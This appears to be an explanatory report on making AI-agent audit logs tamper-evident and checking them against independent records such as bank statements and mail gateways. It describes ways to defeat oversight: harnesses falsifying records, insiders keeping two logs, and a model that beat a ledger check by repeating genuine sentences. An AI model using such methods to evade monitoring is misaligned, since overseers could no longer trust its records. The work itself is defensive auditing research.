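### Destroying old keys

The machine that writes the log often holds a secret key for authenticating it. An intruder who steals the key can rewrite old entries and authenticate the altered versions. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and prevents an intruder from reading entries written before the break-in, or from changing or destroying them without detection.

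The protection against changes comes from replacing the key after every entry and destroying the old one. In a simple version, the machine computes a tag for each entry and then derives the next key:

tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag computed with a secret key, like the tags in SMSR. Before the machine starts logging, a trusted party keeps a copy of the first key, k₁. Suppose an intruder breaks in just after entry 6. The machine then holds only k₇, and nobody can run a hash function backwards to get k₄ from it. The intruder can rewrite entry 4 but can't compute a valid tag for the new version. The trusted party can derive every key from k₁ and check all the tags.

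The trusted party could also forge tags, because checking a tag requires the same key as creating one. If many people need to check the log, the machine can use pairs of private and public keys instead. Each day, it signs the next day's public key with the current private key, then destroys that private key.

Neither version protects entries written after the break-in, because the intruder has the current key. The intruder could also delete the latest entries and stop the logging, which would look as if the machine had stopped early. A recent checkpoint held elsewhere would show that entries are missing.

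Replacing keys protects an honest operator's log from a later intruder, but outsiders must still trust the operator, who could keep a copy of k₁ and forge the entire history at any time.

### Showing different logs to different readers

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. Suppose the first seven entries are the same in both, but entry 8 is the revocation of the false email in one and an approval of the payment in the other. The company shows one log to its auditor and the other to its bank, each with a signed checkpoint. Both logs pass every check described so far.

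Laurie and colleagues warn that a log operator could get around the audits in their standard this way. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy out of the standard.

One remedy is for readers to compare checkpoints. If the auditor and the bank both have a checkpoint for eight entries, the roots must be identical. If one of them has a later checkpoint, a consistency proof must connect it to the earlier one. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots are good evidence that the company kept two logs.

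This works only if the readers know about each other and make the comparison. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) uses independent witnesses, who sign each checkpoint before readers accept it. Before signing, a careful witness asks for proof that the new log extends the last one it signed. A company that keeps two versions of the log would then have to persuade enough witnesses to sign both. Seyedkazemi Ardebili classes the witness feature as experimental, and NovaFabric's tamper tests don't include this case.

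### Agent Flight Recorder

Several research systems from 2026 apply these methods to agents. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, present one that intercepts tool calls and records each as an event with eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had consulted
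- the versions of the software
- any other agent that requested the action

They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly for privacy.

The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a hash tree over every 100. It then connects the root of each batch, Mₜ, to the value for the batch before:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

It publishes Rₜ and a reference to the previous value on a blockchain. The operator keeps the encrypted content of the events, and can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

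This arrangement makes it harder to erase personal data. The recorder derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, which comes from a master secret. Someone with the batch key can therefore recompute an event key after the operator destroys it. To erase one entry, the operator must either store its key differently from the start or re-encrypt everything else.

The full system needed about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Plain logging needed 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The paper's abstract gives the totals as the increase. Roughly every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder prepared a blockchain transaction, which it could do in the background. Both delays are small compared with the time a model call takes.

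Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows the share of attacks that the verifier detected:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
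| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last event, which has no successor. The verifier raised no false alarms.

The 100% figures in the third column are weak evidence that the log would expose a determined insider. The simulated attackers can't have recomputed the hashes after their edits, because a chain without a checkpoint would never have revealed such edits. An insider who rebuilt both the chain and the trees would have been detected only in the setup shown in the last column, where the verifier compares the log with values the insider can't control.

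Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise a complete log. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), their log, like any anchored chain, exposes later edits but not events that never reached the recorder. The researchers also can't vouch for events recorded after an intruder takes over the machine. If the operator loses the stored content and has no other copy, the published value shows only that a log existed.

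The structured events also made investigations easier. When the researchers looked for a particular policy check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. Searching the corresponding field in the structured events returned only the relevant match. But the researchers wrote the questions themselves and compared the recorder with a very basic log, so a company with a good search tool would gain less.

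### NovaFabric and PunkGo

NovaFabric seals the record of a whole agent run instead of sealing each event separately. It signs the record, obtains a timestamp from an outside service and adds the run to a hash tree. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili changed a field, removed the seal or altered the timestamp, verification failed each time.

NovaFabric's effect on speed is unclear. Over 100 pairs of runs, recording increased the running time by an average of 3.2%, but the 95% confidence interval ranges from a 10.5% decrease to a 16.9% increase. The model ran on a machine without a graphics processor, and its speed varied by more than any effect of recording. The average run took up 76 KB.

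Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges the system's main weakness, which is that anyone with the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. In the version for large installations, a separate program signs the records after the agent has written them to disk. Until then, anyone who can edit those files can change them undetected. No independent party has yet tried to verify an exported record.

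*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which keeps a hash tree of agents' actions on the user's own computer. PunkGo takes about 1.3 milliseconds to record an action that changes something and can record about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, as the theory predicts. Creating the proof took 19 milliseconds because the software loaded every hash in the log first. This also made a test with 100,000 entries impractical, though better software could fix the problem.

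When Zhang edited a stored event directly, its inclusion proof failed against the original root. An administrator who stopped the program, edited the event and rebuilt the tree would produce a new root that matched the edited log. Zhang excludes this attack from PunkGo's guarantees. PunkGo can export signed checkpoints for others to keep, but it doesn't yet publish them.

A company's existing monitoring software may have none of these features. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven products for tracing agents and found none that could cryptographically detect changes to stored traces.

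### Where to keep the checkpoints

The simplest arrangement is to send each checkpoint to an outside auditor, who keeps a copy. There are three common alternatives if the parties to a dispute might not trust the auditor's records.

A **timestamping service** receives a hash of the log, not the log itself, and returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. The service is cheap, and anyone who trusts it can check the statement. A timestamp proves that a version of the log existed by a certain time, but doesn't rule out other versions. The service signs any hash it receives, so a company that keeps two logs could get timestamps for both and later produce whichever one suited it.

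A **public transparency log** is a hash tree that an outside organization runs and everyone can read. If a company publishes its checkpoints there, anyone who looks can see whether two of them conflict. Readers have to trust that the organization shows everyone the same log, or rely on witnesses to check this.

A **blockchain** keeps the checkpoint on many computers, so no single organization can remove it or show some readers a different version. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain works for parties that haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. This is somewhat overstated, because readers still have to learn from somewhere else which blockchain account belongs to the company. The researchers also didn't test their system against the alternatives.

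| Place | Whom readers must trust | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | The auditor | Ordinary audits |
| Timestamping service | The service's clock and key | Proving when a record existed |
| Public transparency log | Its operator or the witnesses | Many readers who could receive different versions |
| Blockchain | The network as a whole | Disputes between parties with no trusted intermediary |

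The cost of using a blockchain depends mainly on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that recording one checkpoint per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. At 5,000 entries a day, checkpointing the payment agent's log would cost about $42 a year on the secondary network and $126,000 on the main one. These figures assume fixed fees and an exchange rate of $2,500 per ether, Ethereum's currency, and both can change considerably.

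One checkpoint per 100 entries would leave the payment agent's latest entries exposed for up to 29 minutes if the agent worked at a steady pace. A less active agent would take longer to reach 100 entries, so it is better to issue checkpoints at fixed times as well. Fixed times also make it easier to notice when an operator delays a checkpoint to gain time to change entries.

Publishing a checkpoint in any of these places doesn't establish the exact time or order of events. Brömme points out that a checkpoint shows only that an entry existed by the time of publication. If several agents publish checkpoints on a blockchain, their order may depend on fees and network delays, so the order of the agents' actions has to come from sequence numbers in the log.

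Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in locked storage sufficient for internal checks. They suggest a timestamping service or a transparency log when a company and its auditor already trust the same intermediary, as the payment agent's company and its auditor probably do. The company could send its auditor a signed and timestamped checkpoint every hour, and the auditor's software could request a consistency proof each time. If the company and its auditor neglected these checks, an insider's change could go unnoticed for years, even if every checkpoint were on a blockchain.

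## Checking whether the log is complete

Hash chains and checkpoints reveal later changes to a log, but they don't show that the log is complete or that its entries were true when the harness wrote them. To check either, an auditor has to compare the log with something else.

### When the harness writes something false

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain exposes a harness that writes a false record. They added a chain to the record of aider, a coding agent, and modified the harness to falsify the record during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false record, so there was no later change to detect.

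The researchers kept a second log outside the harness, and it revealed all 28 falsehoods. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites this result from an earlier version of *Hearsay*, and both figures are unchanged in the current version. But this test was the researchers' easiest, because they knew in advance what was false.

Harnesses also lose content without anyone interfering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and leaves both the reply and its request out of the record. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made. The refused calls never ran, so the records omit attempts rather than completed actions. Such gaps were uncommon in other harnesses. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33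 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

They also surveyed the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. Thirteen kept nothing designed for an outsider to check. The other three kept an append-only log, but an outsider could use it only by trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant code. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. Human reviewers checked other parts of the survey but not these judgements. The survey left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

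### How well readers notice alterations

A careful reader might notice inconsistencies in a false record. To test this, Dai and colleagues had the five harnesses carry out fourteen programming tasks. They then falsified 115 records, each by removing, changing or inventing one item, such as by changing a failing test to a passing one. Three models and a panel of twenty people judged the originals and the altered copies without knowing which was which.

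| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught most of the alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the originals as altered. The researchers had refined their changes until a strong model could no longer pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side, so clumsier changes would be easier to notice.

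In a separate test, the researchers showed two of the models the false aider records along with honest ones and asked directly whether each was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, so it could hardly tell them apart, but it rejected all 14 records with an invented sentence. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 11 of the 14 records with an invented sentence, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones.

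With the original records, the models named the fault in a run in 91%, 74% and 81% of cases. But they overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated by anything besides the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. If a company asks a model to investigate a wrong payment from the agent's log alone, the explanation may be convincing even if the log is false.

### Comparing two accounts of the same run

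Dai and colleagues' remedy was to have a separate process write a second account, which they call a ledger. Any harness has to call the model and act on the machine it runs on, so the ledger contains every model request and reply, every process started and every file changed. A program compares the ledger with the harness's record to find items that were omitted, which appear only in the ledger, and items that were invented or changed, which appear only in the record.

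| Test | False or altered items found | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness modified to write falsely | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Altered records from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after later exceptions |
| Altered records from runs with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so it doesn't appear in the ledger's record of model traffic. The researchers had made an exception for this in one record format, and they extended it to two others after seeing the results. The last test is better evidence because they set all the rules before the runs began. The comparison also reported omissions in 15 of the 84 honest records in that test, but SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls from those records.

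An attacker who knows the rules can sometimes get around them. The researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it try to add 100 invented items to records. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger item match only one item in the record, would have stopped the repetitions. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

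The second account also has to cover the right events. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test's output to a passing result before the model saw it, so the ledger's record of model traffic also contained the false result. The ledger's record of processes included the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, which still showed that the test had failed. This record exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter. Similarly, a copy of a payment agent's messages could contain a false statement that a payment went through, but the bank would have no record of it.

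These tests covered only coding agents, on tasks of at most seven minutes. An agent that runs for months would produce more records to match and more chances for mismatches.

### What makes a claim auditable

An auditor with two accounts of an agent's work needs a precise claim to check against them. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim is auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four.

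Suppose the company claims that its agent pays suppliers only into approved accounts. An auditable version could look like this:

| Element | Entry for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Payment policy, version 2: each payment must go to the account that the register listed for the supplier at that moment |
| Actions and period | All supplier payments the agent made from 1 to 31 March |
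| Records and writers | Agent log (the harness), account statement (the bank), history of register changes (the database) |
| Decision rule | Compare every payment on the statement with the register's history |

The company and the auditor should agree on all of this before anyone reads the records. Otherwise the company could narrow the claim after finding a payment that contradicts it.

The paper allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy:

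- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records cover every action, and every action followed the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

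### Why a signed log can't support the claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that the agent's own log is never enough for the verdict "supported". The argument is short. Suppose the agent's March log lists two payments, both into accounts in the register. At least two histories fit this log:

- **History 1:** the agent made only these two payments, so the claim is true.
- **History 2:** the agent also made a third payment, into a thief's account, and the harness didn't record it. The claim is false.

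An auditor who reads only the log sees the same text in both histories, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in History 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in History 1, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

The same argument works for any log in which every payment followed the policy, since there could always be one more payment that the harness left out. A signature doesn't help because the company signs the same two entries in both histories. The hash chain and any checkpoint that an outside auditor holds are also the same, because they depend only on the entries in the log.

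To rule out History 2, the auditor needs a record kept independently of the harness, such as the bank's statement. The statement would show three payments in History 2 and two in History 1.

The proof rests on several assumptions about the people and systems that write the records:

- The agent and the team that runs it write their own log. They may leave actions out but never record an action that didn't happen.
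- The independent writer is outside their control, and they can't change or forge its records.
- The independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it.
- If its records show an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder.

The first assumption is questionable, since Dai and colleagues made a harness invent text. Dropping it would strengthen the conclusion about signed logs, because even more histories would fit the same log. But it would also make contradictions harder to establish. A forbidden payment in the agent's log would no longer prove that the payment took place, so an auditor would have to find it on the bank's statement too.

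Whether the second assumption holds depends on whom the auditor distrusts. The paper counts a mail gateway as independent if another team in the same company runs it. This is reasonable if the auditor is worried about a faulty harness or a dishonest engineer. If the auditor suspects the company's management, the independent record should come from outside the company. In *Hearsay*, the researchers ran the ledger themselves, but for 84 runs they also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the ledger exactly.

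An auditor might object that History 2 is possible but not likely. Professional auditors work with samples and accept small errors, and the paper considers neither practice. If the statements had agreed with the agent's log for years, that would be a good reason to expect this month's log to be complete too. But the evidence would come from comparing the log with an independent record, not from the signatures.

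The proof also doesn't show that an independent record is sufficient. The agent may be able to act through another route that the record doesn't cover, such as a company credit card.

### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies these verdicts to an invented case. A firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them. Before the agent emails an attachment to anyone outside the firm, the firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash. The claim is that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 followed this policy.

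The relevant records are the agent's log, the authorization server's record of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through. The agent's log is signed and has a valid hash chain. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four deliveries from the agent's account.

The fourth email has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have sent it by a route that the harness doesn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no matching grant, so the email would violate the policy if the agent sent it. However, the gateway shows only the shared account, so the verdict is "undecidable". The gateway could settle such cases in future by recording which program sent each message.

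Even the three logged entries may not be the original ones, since nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint.

The case also includes three emails that do appear in the agent's log:

| Email | What the records show | Verdict on this email |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three records agree, and a person approved the grant before delivery | Followed the policy |
| tx-23 | A user confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete record has no grant | Violated the policy |
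| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | The gateway delivered it, but the agent's log has no entry | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim, whatever the auditor later learns about the others. If tx-23 had followed the policy, the claim would be undecidable because of the remaining two. The loss of the server's log is a record-keeping failure, not evidence that tx-31 lacked approval, and the auditor should report it separately.

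The violation in tx-23 matters even though a user did confirm the email, because the agent's own software wrote the confirmation, so its reliability depends on the agent's log. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of guidance for internet systems, also requires agents to back up such a confirmation with a grant from the authorization server. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that a recorded approval contain a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. Even a valid grant doesn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

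The case illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because the researchers made up the records and ran no agent. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Matching the agent's log with the bank's

Comparing two sets of records this way is called reconciliation, and accountants have long done it with bank statements. The company first chooses an independent record for each kind of action its agent can take. The best choice is a record kept by a system that every such action must pass through.

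| Action | Independent record | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bank's statement | Payments from accounts at other banks |
| Outgoing email | Mail gateway's log | Messages through an outside web service |
| Change to the supplier register | Database server's own log | Changes to copies of the register |
| Request to the model | Model provider's stored copy | What the tools did afterwards |
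| Command on the agent's machine | Operating system's log of processes | The content of the command's output |

For the supplier-payment agent, the most important independent record is the bank's. The procedure could run every working day:

1. A program that the agent can't change gets the statement directly from the bank. A copy that has passed through the agent or its harness is no longer independent.
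2. It selects the payments made with the agent's own bank login. Nobody else should use this login, or the company will have the same problem as the firm with the fourth email.
3. It looks for each log entry on the statement, to confirm that the recorded payments took place.
4. It looks for each payment on the statement in the log, to find payments the harness didn't record.
5. A member of the finance staff investigates every mismatch.

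Matching by amount and date is unreliable, because a company may pay the same supplier the same amount twice in a day. The payment tool should therefore give each payment a unique reference that appears in both records. The program should also compare the amount and the recipient's account number. One day's comparison might look like this:

| Reference | Agent's log | Bank's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
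| 1041 | €4,200 to S | €4,200 to S | Match |
| 1042 | €950 to T | €9,500 to T | Different amount |
| 1043 | €1,300 to U | No payment | Missing at the bank |
| 1044 | No entry | €4,200 to S | Missing from the log |

Payment 1042 needs immediate attention. The tool may have misplaced a decimal point, or someone may have changed the amount before or after the harness recorded it. The staff member can compare both figures with the invoice and ask T to return any excess.

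Payment 1043 may still be on its way, so the program should check again the next day. If it still isn't on the statement, the bank may have rejected it, or the harness may have recorded a payment that the agent never made. Either way, the company still owes U the money, and the agent's memory needs correcting so that the agent doesn't treat the invoice as paid.

No check of the log alone would have caught payment 1044. It may be a duplicate of 1041 that the harness failed to record after a crash, or someone may have stolen the agent's login and made the payment. The staff member should ask the bank when and from where the payment order was sent, and block the login until the payment is explained.

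Each explanation belongs in the log as a new entry. If the harness missed a payment, the finance staff can add it, with the bank statement listed as the source and the date they found it.

A match shows only that a payment took place, not that it was right. If the agent paid a thief because of a false email, the payment would appear in both records with the same amount and account number. The auditor therefore also has to compare each account number with the one that was in the register when the agent made the payment, because someone may have changed the register since.

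The same procedure can reveal gaps in the record of what the agent has read. For example, the company could compare the mail server's list of incoming messages with the agent's log. If an email from S is on the server but missing from the log, anyone tracing a false summary back to its source won't find the original in the log.

A second record may also create privacy problems, since a complete copy of the agent's emails would contain a lot of personal data. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends keeping only the fields the decision rule needs. For outgoing emails, the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment may be enough.

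### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including some used for recruitment and credit scoring, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation.

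The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed these duties. They now apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk.

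Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require tamper-evident logs or an independent record, and it doesn't state which records would settle a particular claim. A log that only the harness writes could therefore satisfy the article's wording but fail to support a claim that every action followed the company's policy. By September 2026, a more detailed logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

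The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on more specific rules. One of its working groups adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September 2026 with a new version called *AI Identity Management System*. The July draft states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", and the new version keeps this rule. The July draft also requires each record of an audit event to contain at least:

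- the agent's verified identity
- the user or system it was acting for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any risk information that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access and the reason for it

As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, the list doesn't include the details that determine an action's effect. A payment log could omit the amount and account number and still meet the minimum, but an auditor couldn't properly match it with a bank statement. The draft also leaves the policy and compliance criteria to each company. It is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

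Two other proposals address completeness more directly. An individual draft submitted to the IETF calls for evidence that makes omissions detectable and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. Another IETF draft proposes an architecture in which several participants generate audit records. An auditor could compare these records, but they would be independent only if different parties controlled them.

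A company buying an agent doesn't have to wait for these standards. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests asking any vendor advertising "tamper-proof logs" to identify the record that the agent doesn't write, and to say whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it.
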